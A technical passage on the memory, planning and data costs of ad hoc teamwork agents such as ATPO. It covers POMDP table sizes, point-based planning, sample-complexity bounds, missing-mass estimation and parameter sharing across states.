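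With three objects, a table over a million states can be stored sparsely. But each further object multiplies both the number of states and the number of next states, and by the fifth object even the sparse table is too large to store.

ATPO's set-up times suggest that its tables were dense. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 8 minutes to build each model of the ISR map, which has 1,807 states, and 52 minutes for the CIT map. The CIT map has 2.7 times as many states and took 6.2 times as long, which is close to the factor of 7.1 expected if the program visits every pair of states. At that rate, building one model of the ten-by-ten grid would take about four years, so "unfeasible" is a fair description of tables built this way.

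A computer doesn't have to store the table if it can recalculate the entries. The greedy predator follows a rule that takes a few lines of code, and a program can use that rule to compute any row when the agent needs it and then discard the row. A short rule can therefore contain all the information in an enormous table, and planning by simulation builds on this fact. Recalculating rows saves memory but takes more computing time.

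### Using the transitions during play

ATPO uses the table at every step to update its belief states. For one team-task, this takes roughly one multiplication for each pair of a current and a next state, since the agent knows which action it took. That is 23 million multiplications with a dense table of the CIT map, and 24 million (970,200 × 25) with a sparse table of the ten-by-ten grid. An ordinary processor can do either in a fraction of a second, so ATPO's method of identifying its team could run on the largest *RecBayes* grid if the tables are sparse and there are three objects.

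The belief state is small by comparison. It holds one number per state, so it takes about 8 MB for each team-task on the ten-by-ten grid. With five objects, it would take 72 GB.

In the first paper on ATPO, Ribeiro and colleagues measured the time per decision on grids from three by three to six by six, or 81 to 1,296 states. This time grew much more slowly than the time needed to prepare the policies beforehand. However, these measurements are for one library, and the work during play also grows in proportion to the number of team-tasks.

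An agent doesn't always need the whole table. If it knows exactly where all three objects start, each object can be in at most 25 cells after three turns, so at most 25³ = 15,625 states are possible, or 1.6% of the total. An agent that plans only from its present situation can ignore the rest for now. ATPO calculates its best responses before the starting positions in a trial are known, so it has to cover every possible start.

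### Possible observations and observations that can occur

The figure of 2¹²⁵ comes from the way *RecBayes* encodes the agent's five-by-five window, as five layers of 25 numbers. One layer marks the walls, others mark individual teammates, and so on. If each of the 125 numbers is either 0 or 1, the array can hold 2¹²⁵ patterns, or about 4 × 10³⁷. An observation table with a column for each pattern would be too large to store.

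However, most of these patterns describe impossible situations, such as a teammate standing in all 25 cells at once. If the state fully determines the view, there can't be more distinct views than states. The largest *RecBayes* grid would then have at most 970,200 distinct views, and its observation table would need only one label per state, making it far smaller than the transition table.

The real number is probably much smaller. For example, a view might show the walls and two other objects, each in its own layer. When no wall is visible, each object is in one of 24 cells or out of sight, which gives 601 combinations. There are 24 other cases in which a wall is visible, each with fewer free cells. Together, these cases give 5,289 distinct views on both the seven-by-seven and ten-by-ten grids. Apples and the agents' levels would add more, but the number of views depends mainly on the window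 and what can appear in it.

This depends on how the environment generates the view. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a fixed window around the agent and mention no sensor noise. They adapted it from Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2022). *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a foraging game in which each agent receives a list of the positions of the agents and food within its field of view. That version has no sensor noise either, although the agents may fail to receive one another's observations. A list of positions and a stack of layers can carry the same information, but the stack has far more possible patterns. The figure of 2¹²⁵ is therefore best read as the number of patterns the encoding allows, and it is a poor measure of how hard the environment is.

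Some kinds of noise can change this. In ATPO's gridworld, the agent observes nothing, a teammate or a wall in each of the four neighbouring cells, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. It misses each teammate or wall with probability 0.2, so a state in which it stands in a corner next to its teammate can produce 2³ = 8 different observations. Only 33 of the 81 combinations can occur, because there is only one teammate and, on an open five-by-five grid, the agent never has walls on opposite sides. With a five-by-five window, missing an object would add no new observations, because the view would be the same as when the object is out of sight.

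A camera with faulty pixels is different. If each of the 125 numbers flips with probability 0.01, every state can produce every one of the 2¹²⁵ patterns, and nobody can list them in a table. The agent can still calculate the probability of the view it has actually received. If the view differs from the correct one in d places, the probability is

O(o | s) = 0.01^d × 0.99^(125 − d).

This is enough for Bayes' rule, because the agent updates only on observations it has received. Planning is harder because the planner has to consider possible future observations, and with this kind of noise it would have to sample them.

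### When teammates remember

A third kind of growth comes from time. In ATPO's gridworld the agent has five actions and 81 possible observations, so every step adds one of 405 combinations to its history. There are 405³, or about 66 million, histories of three steps, and about 10¹³⁰ of 50 steps. In general the number is

(actions × observations)ᵗ

after t steps. A table with one row per history would be useless after a few turns, and ATPO avoids it because a correct belief state contains everything in the history that matters.

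This relies on the Markov property. If a teammate's next move depends on what it did or saw earlier, the current positions no longer determine the probabilities, and the usual remedy is to add the teammate's memory to the state. This memory can be small. In ATPO's power plant, the state records which of three rooms the team has explored, which multiplies the number of arrangements by at most eight. A teammate's commitment to one side of the prey can be recorded with one extra bit.

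The number of states grows quickly when the agent doesn't know what its teammate pays attention to. If a teammate on the CIT map has the same five actions and 81 observations as the agent, and its behaviour may depend on anything in its last step, the number of states rises from 4,831 to about 2 million. If its last two steps matter, there are about 790 million.

A teammate with a limited view might also keep a belief state of its own. In the interactive POMDP, the agent holds beliefs about the other agent's beliefs, which may include beliefs about the agent's own beliefs. *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) notes that in one method for solving such models, the set of beliefs the other agent might hold grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead. The method couldn't plan beyond a few steps even in small test problems.

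Hoang and Low's solution is to assume that the other agent sees the whole state and reasons to a fixed depth about what its partner will do. The other agent's move then depends only on the current state, so its behaviour fits in a table with one row per state. They prove that, for an agent that expects its partner to move at random, the resulting values are nearly right if both sensors and movements are nearly exact. ATPO's models similarly assume that teammates choose their moves from the full state. This could easily be wrong for human teammates, who act on what they have seen and remember.

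### Planning when the state is hidden

Finding a best response is the most demanding use of the tables. If the agent can see the state, it can solve the MDP by recalculating the value of every state until the values settle. Each pass uses every transition once. On the ten-by-ten grid with three objects and a sparse table, a pass takes 121 million multiplications, and 200 passes are plenty with a discount of 0.95. An ordinary computer would finish in minutes.

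If the state is hidden, the policy must specify an action for every belief state, and there are infinitely many. A simplified version of the workshop robot shows how planners handle this. The robot either waits at the bench, which earns 10 if its teammate is there and nothing otherwise, or fetches parts, which earns 4 in both cases. These plans can be written as the lists (10, 0) and (4, 4), with one number per state. If the robot thinks the teammate is at the bench with probability 0.3, it should fetch, because waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and fetching is worth 4. Above a probability of 0.4, it should wait. Researchers call these lists alpha vectors, and a policy for a POMDP is a collection of them. The agent takes the dot product of each vector with its belief state and follows the plan with the highest result.

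The trouble is the number of plans. A longer plan consists of an action and then, for each observation that might follow, one of the shorter plans. If there are N shorter plans, the number of longer ones is

actions × N^observations.

With five actions and 81 observations, there are five one-step plans and 5 × 5⁸¹, or about 2 × 10⁵⁷, two-step plans. Almost all of the two-step plans are worthless, but an exact algorithm must still rule them out. In *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) call the exponential growth in the number of plans the curse of history. They distinguish it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which arises because a belief state has as many dimensions as the environment has states.

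Point-based planning avoids both by planning only for a sample of belief states that the agent could reach. For each sampled belief, the planner keeps only the best plan found so far, so the number of alpha vectors never exceeds the number of sampled beliefs. *Perseus* (Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) introduced the version that ATPO uses. At each stage, Perseus picks a sampled belief at random and calculates an improved plan for it. That plan often improves the value of many other sampled beliefs too, so Perseus skips those and picks from the rest until every sampled belief has improved. This saves a lot of computation because a few plans may cover thousands of beliefs.

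*Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) explains that a planner can get guarantees by covering the whole space of beliefs at a given spacing or by following every course of play to depth t. The first takes a number of beliefs that is exponential in the dimension of the space, and the second takes a number that is exponential in t. For example, if every probability is a multiple of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs about two states, 66 about three, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ about the 241 states of the NTU map, ATPO's smallest building.

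In practice, far fewer belief points are enough than the worst-case guarantees require. Pineau and colleagues report good results with very few, sometimes fewer than the number of states. ATPO's planner used 5,000 for the NTU map and 8,000 for the CIT map, and the resulting policies did nearly as well as agents that could observe everything. Both maps are far from the worst case.

### What planning cost in ATPO's experiments

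Ribeiro and colleagues report how long it took to build and solve each model. The times are averages for a single team-task.

| Domain | States | Observations | Time to build | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 97 or 105 | 6 | 1 second | 43 seconds |
| NTU map | 241 | 81 | 14 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Gridworld | 626 | 81 | 27 seconds | 41 minutes |
| Pursuit, both vary | 626 | 81 | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
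| Overcooked | 1,730 | 1,730 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| ISR map | 1,807 | 81 | 8 minutes | 6 hours |
| MIT map | 2,163 | 81 | 12 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| Pentagon map | 2,653 | 81 | 16 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| CIT map | 4,831 | 81 | 52 minutes | 11.9 hours |

The number of states only roughly predicts these times. The gridworld and the pursuit game have the same number of states and observations, but the pursuit game took more than four times as long. The Pentagon map has almost 50% more states than the ISR map but took less time. Times also varied widely within a domain, with a standard deviation of 5 hours for the CIT map and 41 minutes for the gridworld, as large as the average.

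Overcooked is the most telling case. It has nearly as many states as the ISR map and 21 times as many observations, yet the planner solved it 67 times faster. Hoang and Low give a formula for the cost of improving the plans for all the sampled beliefs once, which is proportional to

actions × observations × (sampled beliefs)² × states.

Their version has another factor for the other agent's moves, which ATPO treats as part of the environment. The planner used 1,800 beliefs for Overcooked, which has four actions, and 5,000 for the ISR map, which has five. With those numbers, the formula predicts that Overcooked will take about twice as long as the ISR map.

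The formula fails here because the agent sees the whole state in Overcooked, so after one step it is always certain which state it is in. That leaves only 1,730 possible beliefs, and only a few observations can follow any given action. On the ISR map the agent can't see its own position and misses things a fifth of the time, so the number of different beliefs it can hold may be unlimited. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because the maps also differ in their actions, the number of sampled beliefs and the length of the trials. But a 67-fold difference in the opposite direction from the formula's prediction is hard to explain without the hidden state.

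In the first ATPO paper, Ribeiro and colleagues solved the same pursuit tasks with the state visible and with it hidden. The solution time grew in proportion to the number of states when the state was visible, and faster when it was hidden. In the larger grids, solving the tasks with the state hidden took several orders of magnitude longer.

The library multiplies this work, since the agent needs a best response to every team-task. Solving the three team-tasks for the CIT map took about 36 hours in total, and solving all of ATPO's libraries took about 150 hours. Solving time grows linearly with the number of team-tasks, which is much better than the exponential growth with the number of possible teammates that Ribeiro and colleagues attribute to interactive POMDPs. The solving also happens before the agent meets its team and can be split across computers.

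### Which cost binds first

For an agent like ATPO, planning time with a hidden state becomes a problem long before memory does. At 4,831 states, a dense table takes less than a gigabyte and an update takes a fraction of a second, but each best response takes half a day. If solving time grew in proportion to the number of states, the ten-by-ten grid would take about 100 days per team-task. At the growth rate seen between the NTU and CIT maps, where 20 times as many states took 71 times as long, it would take about two and a half years. These are loose extrapolations from slow and variable measurements, and a faster solver or better hardware would reduce them. The planner would also need 62 GB to store 8,000 beliefs in full on that grid. Many beliefs contain mostly zeros and would compress well, but alpha vectors would not, because a plan has a value in every state.

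Dense tables become too large next, at a few tens of thousands of states. With five actions, 20,000 states take up 16 GB and 40,000 take up 64 GB. Sparse tables work up to around a million states in these grids, but a fourth or fifth moving object makes them too large as well. The number of possible observations would be the last limit, and would matter only if the sensors could scramble the view cell by cell or the planner listed every possible pattern.

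This order depends on the hidden state. An agent that sees everything could store and solve the three-object grids with sparse tables, and then the number of teammates would set the limit. *RecBayes* avoids the planning problem by training neural networks for its best responses, and it uses another network instead of tables to identify the team. Its environments were too large for ATPO as built, but those with three objects were small enough to apply Bayes' rule.

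Someone also has to fill in the entries. ATPO's experts could, because they knew exactly how the grid worked and how each teammate chose its moves. For an agent that has only watched its teammates play, 121 million entries is a lot to learn, even though they fit in 2 GB.

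## Why every row of a table needs its own data

Even with unlimited memory and computing time, an agent needs a source for the numbers in its tables. For ATPO, experts wrote them down. An agent that learns them by watching its teammates needs data for every row, because a move seen in one state changes only that state's row.

An unvisited row still gives each of the five actions its prior probability of 1/5, even if the agent has watched a teammate make the same choice a thousand times from the neighbouring cell. Hoang and Low avoid this by replacing the independent rows with a few hidden parameters that govern the teammate's behaviour in every state.

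### How accurate a row becomes

The usual measure of error for an estimated distribution is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over the actions, where p is an action's true probability and q is the estimate. It is the average amount by which the estimated log-probability of the next move falls below the true one. With an error of 0.1 per move, the table typically gives a sequence of ten moves a probability about 2.7 times too low.

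Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, studies the add-one rule, which is the count table with α = 1. With d actions and n visits, its expected error is at most

log(1 + (d − 1)/(n + 1)).

The table below applies this to five actions. The last column shows how many recorded steps would be needed to visit every state of the ten-by-ten grid that many times, if the steps were spread evenly over its 970,200 states.

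| Visits to a row | Expected error, at most | Steps needed for the whole grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 3.9 million |
| 10 | 0.31 | 9.7 million |
| 37 | 0.10 | 36 million |
| 400 | 0.01 | 388 million |

No other rule can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor if the teammate might take all its actions about equally often. A predictable teammate is easier to learn, and Mourtada proposes setting the prior count to D/d, where D is the number of different actions seen so far. If a teammate goes up on all four visits to a state, the add-one rule gives "up" a probability of 5/9, or 0.56. The adjusted rule, with a prior count of 1/5, gives 4.2/5, or 0.84. It needs fewer visits to learn a predictable teammate, but a row without visits still contains only the prior.

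### The chance of meeting a new state

An empty row matters only if the agent reaches the state it represents. The missing mass is the probability that another state drawn from the same kind of play will be absent from the agent's records.

The agent can estimate the probability that its next state will be new without knowing how many states exist. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited partly to Alan Turing, is the share of recorded steps whose state appears exactly once. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain in *Just Wing It* why this works. Removing one step from the record and comparing its state with the rest imitates meeting a new step, and the removed state looks new exactly when it occurs once in the full record. For n independent samples, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case squared error between 0.6080/n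 and 0.6179/n, so with 50,000 samples the estimate is typically within half a percentage point.

If play on the ten-by-ten grid visited all 970,200 states equally often, about 47,500 of 50,000 recorded steps would be in states that occur only once in the record, which gives a missing mass of 95%. The missing mass would fall to 36% after a million steps and to 0.6% after five million.

Successive steps of a hunt are not independent, which can badly distort the estimate. If a team stays where it is nine times out of ten and otherwise jumps to one of ten million states at random, a record of 50,000 steps covers about 5,000 states, so the missing mass is 99.95%. Yet the Good-Turing estimate is below 10%, because most of the states in the record appear several times in a row. Pananjady and colleagues correct for this by ignoring a window of neighbouring steps when they check whether a state appears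 elsewhere. The window has to be longer than the time it takes for the team's state to become nearly independent of its earlier state.

### 50,000 steps in ten trillion states

Barrett and colleagues recorded 50,000 steps of play for each type of past teammate to build the teammate models for their agent, PLASTIC. Their largest grid is 20 by 20, so each of the five animals can be in any of 400 cells, giving 400⁵ (about 10¹³) states. Even if no state recurred, 50,000 steps would cover about 5 in every billion states.

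This is the least favourable way to count. Because the grid wraps around, a table needs only positions relative to the predator whose move it predicts, which reduces it to 400⁴, or about 26 billion, rows. Each step also includes the moves of four predators, giving 200,000 examples. These would fill at most 8 of every million rows.

Coverage could be misleading if a team spent nearly all its time in a few states, but nothing suggests that a few hundred states account for most of the play in these hunts. Predators gather around the prey, so the states aren't equally likely, but the prey moves at random and reappears at a random place after each capture, which spreads play over the grid. A table would work well if, for example, the frequency of the j-th most common state were proportional to 1/j². Then 50,000 steps would contain only a few hundred different states, and the missing mass would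 be around 0.3%.

### Bounds from imitation learning

The closest theory comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded episodes without seeing any rewards. Copying an expert's move and predicting a teammate's move require the same estimate.

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) study a learner that has N recorded episodes of an expert's behaviour. Each episode has H steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The expert may follow a different table at each step. The learner copies the expert's action in recorded states and acts arbitrarily in the others. If the expert is deterministic, the learner makes mistakes only in states missing from the recordings.

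A state that occurs at a given step with probability p is absent from all N episodes with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. It therefore contributes p(1 − p)ᴺ to the missing mass, which is never more than about 0.37/N. Adding up over |S| states gives a chance of error of order |S|/N per step. One mistake can take the learner somewhere the expert never went, where it may earn nothing for the rest of the episode. There are H chances to make such a mistake, and each can cost up to H, so the expected loss is at most of order

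|S|H²/N.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than this in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches. For the ten-by-ten grid and episodes of 50 steps, a learner would need about 485 million episodes to keep the loss below 10% of the maximum reward, ignoring constant factors. A learner that already knows how the environment responds to each action, as ad hoc agents usually do, can reduce the loss to order |S|H^1.5/N and would need about 69 million.

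The |S|/N part of the argument applies directly to an ad hoc agent that fills a table by watching a team. The H² factor applies less directly, since a wrong prediction harms the agent only if it changes what the agent does. But the agent has a similar problem, because it replaces one member of the team it watched, and its own moves can take the team into states that the original team never reached.

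In the bounds of Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, the logarithm of the number of candidate policies takes the place of the number of states. Their learner has a finite set Π of policies and picks the one that gives the recorded actions the highest likelihood. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, and the total reward per episode is at most R, then after n episodes the loss is at most

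8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability 1 − δ.

A table that allows any of five actions in each of 970,200 states represents 5^970,200 deterministic policies. The natural logarithm of that number is 970,200 × 1.609, or about 1.6 million. The formula gives about 125 million episodes as enough to guarantee a loss of at most 10% of R. If Π is instead a library of 32 known policies and δ is 0.05, about 570 episodes are enough, however many states the environment has. Both figures are upper bounds, so a learner may need fewer.

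When rewards come at every step, this bound grows linearly in H, whereas the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues grows as H². The results are consistent because Foster and colleagues' calculation for a single table assumes that the expert follows the same policy throughout the episode. With a separate table for each step, log |Π| is H times larger, so their bound also grows as H².

The guarantee depends on Π containing the expert's policy. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) needs a similar condition for ad hoc agents. It proves that posteriors become correct, but only for cases where the agent's list of types includes the true ones. In imitation learning, *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) replaces the requirement with a structural assumption about the environment.

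Random experts are harder to copy. For them, Foster and colleagues' bound shrinks only as 1/√n in the worst case, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) describes that rate as inevitable if the expert may be suboptimal. Rajaraman and colleagues report a loss of order |S|H² log(N)/N even for random experts, but they average over all the records the learner might have received, so lucky errors cancel unlucky ones. Foster and colleagues limit the loss from a single record, which is all an agent gets, so their slower rate is the relevant one.

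### Learning when the state is hidden

All these results assume that the learner sees the state. If it doesn't, learning can take far more data. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that finding a nearly optimal policy in a POMDP can take a number of episodes exponential in the episode's length. In the standard example, a combination lock, only one sequence of actions earns a reward. The observations don't show whether the agent's actions so far are correct, so it can do little except try every sequence. With five actions, there are about 10 million sequences of ten steps and 9 × 10³⁴ of fifty steps.

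Few environments are that uninformative, so researchers study "revealing" POMDPs, in which observations carry some information about the hidden state. In the single-step version, different probability distributions over the hidden state must immediately produce distinguishably different observations. In the multi-step version, the agent may need several steps of acting and observing to tell the distributions apart. A five-by-five window generally fails the single-step condition, because the agent sees the same empty cells wherever an out-of-view teammate is.

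For the multi-step version, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of episodes must grow at least as fast as |S|^1.5, compared with |S| when the state is visible. At 970,200 states, the extra factor is about 985, again ignoring constants. With the best known algorithms, the number of episodes grows as |S|², so the minimum growth rate is somewhere between |S|^1.5 and |S|². These are worst-case results for an agent that learns the whole environment by acting in it. An ad hoc agent that knows the rules of the grid and only has to learn its teammates' habits has less to learn, but the bounds don't show how much less.

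### When a table calls something impossible

Sparse data causes particular trouble in Bayes' rule. A table of raw frequencies gives probability zero to any action the agent has not seen in a given state. If the teammate then takes that action, the team's posterior probability drops to zero and stays there, and the KL divergence is infinite.

This can easily happen to the correct team. Suppose that each row of its table is estimated from ten recorded moves, and that in every state the teammate has one unusual action, which it takes with probability 0.05. That action is missing from about 60% of the rows, so at each step there is a 3% chance that the teammate takes an action to which its own table gives zero probability. Over 50 steps in different states, there is a 78% chance that this happens at least once, so the agent would probably eliminate the correct team. If every table in the library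 gave the observed action zero probability, the agent could not compute a posterior, because it would have to divide by zero.

One fix is smoothing, which adds a prior count to every entry. With the add-one rule, the missing action has a probability of 1/15 after ten recorded moves. If a rival team's table gives the action a probability of 0.5, observing it multiplies the odds against the correct team by 7.5. Two ordinary moves that each favour the correct team by a factor of 4 more than offset this.

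Smoothing can outweigh the data in a transition table, because each row has an entry for every next state. If the same next state followed all ten recorded moves, adding one to each of 970,200 entries would give that state a probability of only 11/970,210, or about 1 in 88,000. Adding counts only for the 25 or so next states that the rules allow solves this, and so does Mourtada's smaller prior count.

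The other fix is the polynomial-weights update, which multiplies each model's weight by 1 − η(1 − L), where L is the probability the model gave to the observed event. With η = 0.5, a model that gave the event probability 0 loses only half its weight relative to one that gave it probability 1.

Barrett and colleagues say that this update is guaranteed to find the true model if the library contains it. That is right for deterministic teammates, because the true model then predicts every move with probability 1 and never loses weight. It can fail when teammates act at random. Suppose that a teammate goes east 70% of the time and west otherwise, and that the library holds the true model and a rival that always predicts east. With η = 0.5, the logarithm of the true model's weight falls by an average of 0.243 per move:

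0.7 log 0.85 + 0.3 log 0.65 = −0.243.

The rival keeps all its weight when the teammate goes east and loses half when the teammate goes west, so its log weight changes by an average of 0.3 log 0.5 = −0.208 per move. After 100 moves, the odds typically favour the rival by about 33 to 1. Bayes' rule would have correctly eliminated the rival at the teammate's first step west.

*On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (2019) finds a similar fault in the sum posterior, which adds a type's likelihoods over time instead of multiplying them. In one of its examples, the probabilities settle at 2/3 for the true type and 1/3 for a wrong one, however long the agent watches. The usual product posterior identifies the true type in the same example. The sum posterior is reliable if the types' predictions rarely overlap and their actions are nearly deterministic.

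Smoothing is the safer fix for tables learned from counts because it does not change Bayes' rule. Polynomial weights suit a library of nearly deterministic team models, none of them exactly right, which is roughly the situation Barrett and colleagues designed their agent for.

### Telling known teams apart

A good objection is that an ad hoc agent with a library of K known teams doesn't have to learn a new teammate's behaviour from nothing. It only has to work out which of those teams it has met, which takes far less evidence.

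The amount of evidence depends on how much the teams differ. In the example of the greedy and teammate-aware teams, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for a step east, each move shifts the odds by a factor of 4 one way or the other. When the team is greedy, the logarithm of the odds in its favour rises on average by

0.8 log 4 − 0.2 log 4 = 0.83

per move. This is the KL divergence between the two teams' behaviour in that state. Reaching a posterior of 99% from even odds requires a total of log 99, or 4.6, which takes about six moves. With 32 equally likely teams that all differ from the true one this much, it takes about ten. The number of states doesn't enter the calculation at all. The figure of 570 episodes for a library of 32 policies reflects the same advantage, since log 32 is 3.5 and the corresponding number for a full table is 1.6 million.

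The objection is correct about identification, but it assumes that the agent already has the likelihoods. To update its posterior, the agent must know how likely each team was to make the observed move in that state. If it learned the library as tables, it makes the same uniform prediction for every team in a state that is missing from all their records, so the odds between teams stay the same after a move there, however differently the teams behave.

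Sparse data makes the agent much slower to identify the team. Suppose it has 50,000 recorded steps for each of the two teams on the ten-by-ten grid, visits all states equally often and uses the add-one rule. At any step, each team's table has a 5% chance of containing the current state, usually from a single visit, which raises the probability of the recorded action only from 1/5 to 1/3. On average, the agent gains about 0.0125 in log odds per move, compared with 0.83 with exact tables, so it needs about 370 moves instead of six to reach 99% confidence. On Barrett and colleagues' twenty-by-twenty grid, the same calculation gives nearly 4 billion moves. Real play is more concentrated, so the true numbers would be lower, but they would fall to a useful level only if a hunt kept returning to a tiny part of the grid.

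An agent with more data on some teams than others can come to think a team is likely mainly because it knows little about that team. If one team's table has a well-filled row that gives the observed move a probability of 0.1, and the same row in another team's table is empty and gives the move 0.2, the observation doubles the odds of the second team relative to the first.

ATPO avoided these problems because its experts used each teammate's rule to fill in every row. An agent could also learn such a rule from its records, but that means applying what it saw in one state to other states, which a table with separate rows doesn't allow.

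## Bayesian models that share parameters between states

An agent can predict a teammate's behaviour in states the agent has never visited if it assumes that this behaviour is related across states. It can still keep a posterior, but over the parameters that the states share, which may be far fewer than the entries in a table. Methods that do this differ in their assumptions and in how closely their updates follow Bayes' rule.

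### Treating states as identical

The simplest assumption is that a teammate behaves the same way in several states. Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006), in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, call this parameter tying. If an expert knows that several unknown probabilities are equal, the agent keeps one set of Dirichlet counts for all of them, and the update remains exact. The robot in the Follow problem did this by using the same five counts for a person wherever that person stood.

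Sharing parameters between states can greatly reduce the number of counts and the amount of data a model needs. If a teammate behaved identically everywhere on the ten-by-ten grid, the model would need 5 counts instead of 4.85 million. It would reach an expected error of about 0.1 after 37 recorded moves, compared with 36 million steps for a model with separate rows.

Few teammates behave the same way in every state. A greedy predator, for example, steps east if the prey is to the east and west if the prey is to the west. If the agent shares one set of parameters across all states, its estimates converge on roughly equal probabilities for the four directions, which are useless as predictions. Sharing parameters only between states in which the prey lies in the same direction would still be wrong for a teammate-aware predator, whose moves also depend on where its teammates are.

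More data can't correct the error from tying states in which a teammate behaves differently. If a teammate has two actions and takes the first with probability 0.9 in half of the tied states and 0.1 in the other half, the shared estimate settles at 0.5, and its error stays at 0.37 per move however many moves the agent observes. A model with a separate row for each state would have a smaller expected error after two visits to each.

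Hoang and Low object that tying is too restrictive for most real problems. A driver doesn't do the same thing at every distance from a junction, but the same reaction time and braking habits affect the driver's actions at all of them.

### A few hidden parameters behind every action

Interactive Bayesian RL (I-BRL) replaces the table with a formula P(c | s, λ), which gives the probability that the other agent takes action c in state s, given hidden parameters λ. An expert supplies the formula and a prior over λ. The learning agent must know the rules of the environment and observe both the state and the other agent's actions.

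If the agent has seen action c in state s a total of nₛ(c) times, Bayes' rule gives

P(λ | data) ∝ P(λ) × Π P(c | s, λ)^nₛ(c),

where the product runs over all states and actions. The order of the moves doesn't matter, so the agent can record the posterior exactly by keeping the counts alongside the prior. This is Hoang and Low's first theorem. It holds for any prior that a finite set of numbers can describe, and the posterior doesn't have to belong to the same family of distributions as the prior.

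Suppose a teammate steps towards the prey with probability λ when the prey is near, and with probability λ² when it is far away, because the teammate then has to spot the prey twice. The agent starts with a uniform prior over λ, so it expects a step towards a distant prey with probability 0.33. It then sees the teammate step towards a nearby prey in three out of four moves. The average of λ is now 0.67. The average of λ², which is the agent's prediction for a distant prey, has risen from 0.33 to 0.48, although the agent has never seen the teammate in that situation.

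If the teammate next fails to approach a distant prey, the posterior becomes proportional to λ³(1 − λ)(1 − λ²). This is no longer a Dirichlet distribution, but the counts still describe it completely, and the average of λ falls to 0.59. With realistic formulas the averages rarely have a closed form, so Hoang and Low estimate them by sampling λ from the prior and weighting each sample by how well it explains the data. This makes the predictions approximate, although the stored posterior is exact.

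Planning is much harder. The value of a plan now depends on λ, so an alpha vector becomes an alpha function, with a value for every possible λ. A longer plan needs a continuation for each combination of next state and action by the other agent. In Hoang and Low's traffic problem there are 900 states, 3 actions for the agent's car and 5 for the other car. The exact algorithm would start with three one-step plans per state and construct 3 × 3⁴⁵⁰⁰ two-step plans for each state, a number with more than 2,000 digits. The formula for each plan's value also becomes up to 4,500 times longer with every extra step.

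Hoang and Low limit the number of plans by keeping only the best ones for a sample of reachable posteriors, as point-based POMDP planners do for belief states. They keep the formulas short by replacing each one, after every step, with the closest combination of a fixed set of functions. Planning time is then polynomial in the size of the problem.

They also describe a simpler version that stores the value of each plan only at the sampled values of λ. Planning then means solving an ordinary POMDP in which the agent doesn't know which sample is right. The agent again has a library, but a formula generated its members, and each member covers every state.

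The traffic problem is based on a near-accident between two cars in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles. Each car has six possible positions and five speeds. The other driver's λ consists of four numbers: acceleration, braking, reaction time and how far the driver's speed may drop below the intended one. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 50 for crossing the junction and loses 250 in a collision. Hoang and Low tested the agent against 100 randomly generated drivers, running 20 simulations of 100 steps for each.

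I-BRL did significantly better than BPVI, the count-based method of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, and also better than a car that assumed average values for all four parameters. It closed roughly half the gap between that car and one that knew the driver's true parameters. Hoang and Low attribute most of the remaining gap to the car driving slowly and cautiously at the start of each encounter, before it had learned much.

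They explain BPVI's poor result by its failure to generalise across states, since in 100 steps it can visit at most 100 of its 900 rows. That is probably part of the reason, but BPVI also plans differently from I-BRL, looking only one step ahead when it values information. I-BRL also beat BPVI in two smaller tests, a five-state chain and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the opponents' probabilities in each state were independent and there was nothing to share between states. The traffic experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from sharing parameters.

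It also can't show what happens if the formula is wrong, because Hoang and Low generated the drivers from the same formula and prior that the car used. With a different kind of driver, the posterior would concentrate on the λ that fits best, possibly with very little uncertainty left. Some behaviour would make the update fail altogether. For example, the formula doesn't allow a car to go from a standstill to 4 metres per second in one step under any λ, so a driver who did this would reduce the probability of every λ to zero.

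### State variables that depend on only a few others

A factored model needs less specific knowledge. It splits the state into variables, such as the position of each predator, and predicts each variable from the few that influence it, called its parents. The probability of the next state is the product

P(s′ | s, a) = Π P(xᵢ′ | parents of xᵢ, a).

The arrows from parents to the variables they influence form a graph known as a dynamic Bayesian network.

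*Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (Ross and Pineau, 2008) studies an operator who looks after a network of computers. Each computer is either running or has failed, so a network of ten has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. A computer keeps running with probability 0.967 if none of its neighbours has failed, and 0.783 if two have. A failed computer stays down until the operator reboots it.

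If the ten computers are connected in a line, the next state of each of the eight computers between the ends depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Each of these computers therefore needs 2³ = 8 probabilities, one for each combination of states. The two computers at the ends have only one neighbour and need 4 each, so the whole line needs 8 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 72. The table below gives the number of probabilities to learn for the three networks that Ross and Pineau tested, when the operator reboots nothing.

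| | Line of 10 computers | Tree of 13 | Two dense groups of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1,024 | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| Full transition table | 1.05 million | 67 million | 17 million |
| Every computer depends on all the others | 10,240 | 106,496 | 49,152 |
| True connections only | 72 | 148 | at least 768 |
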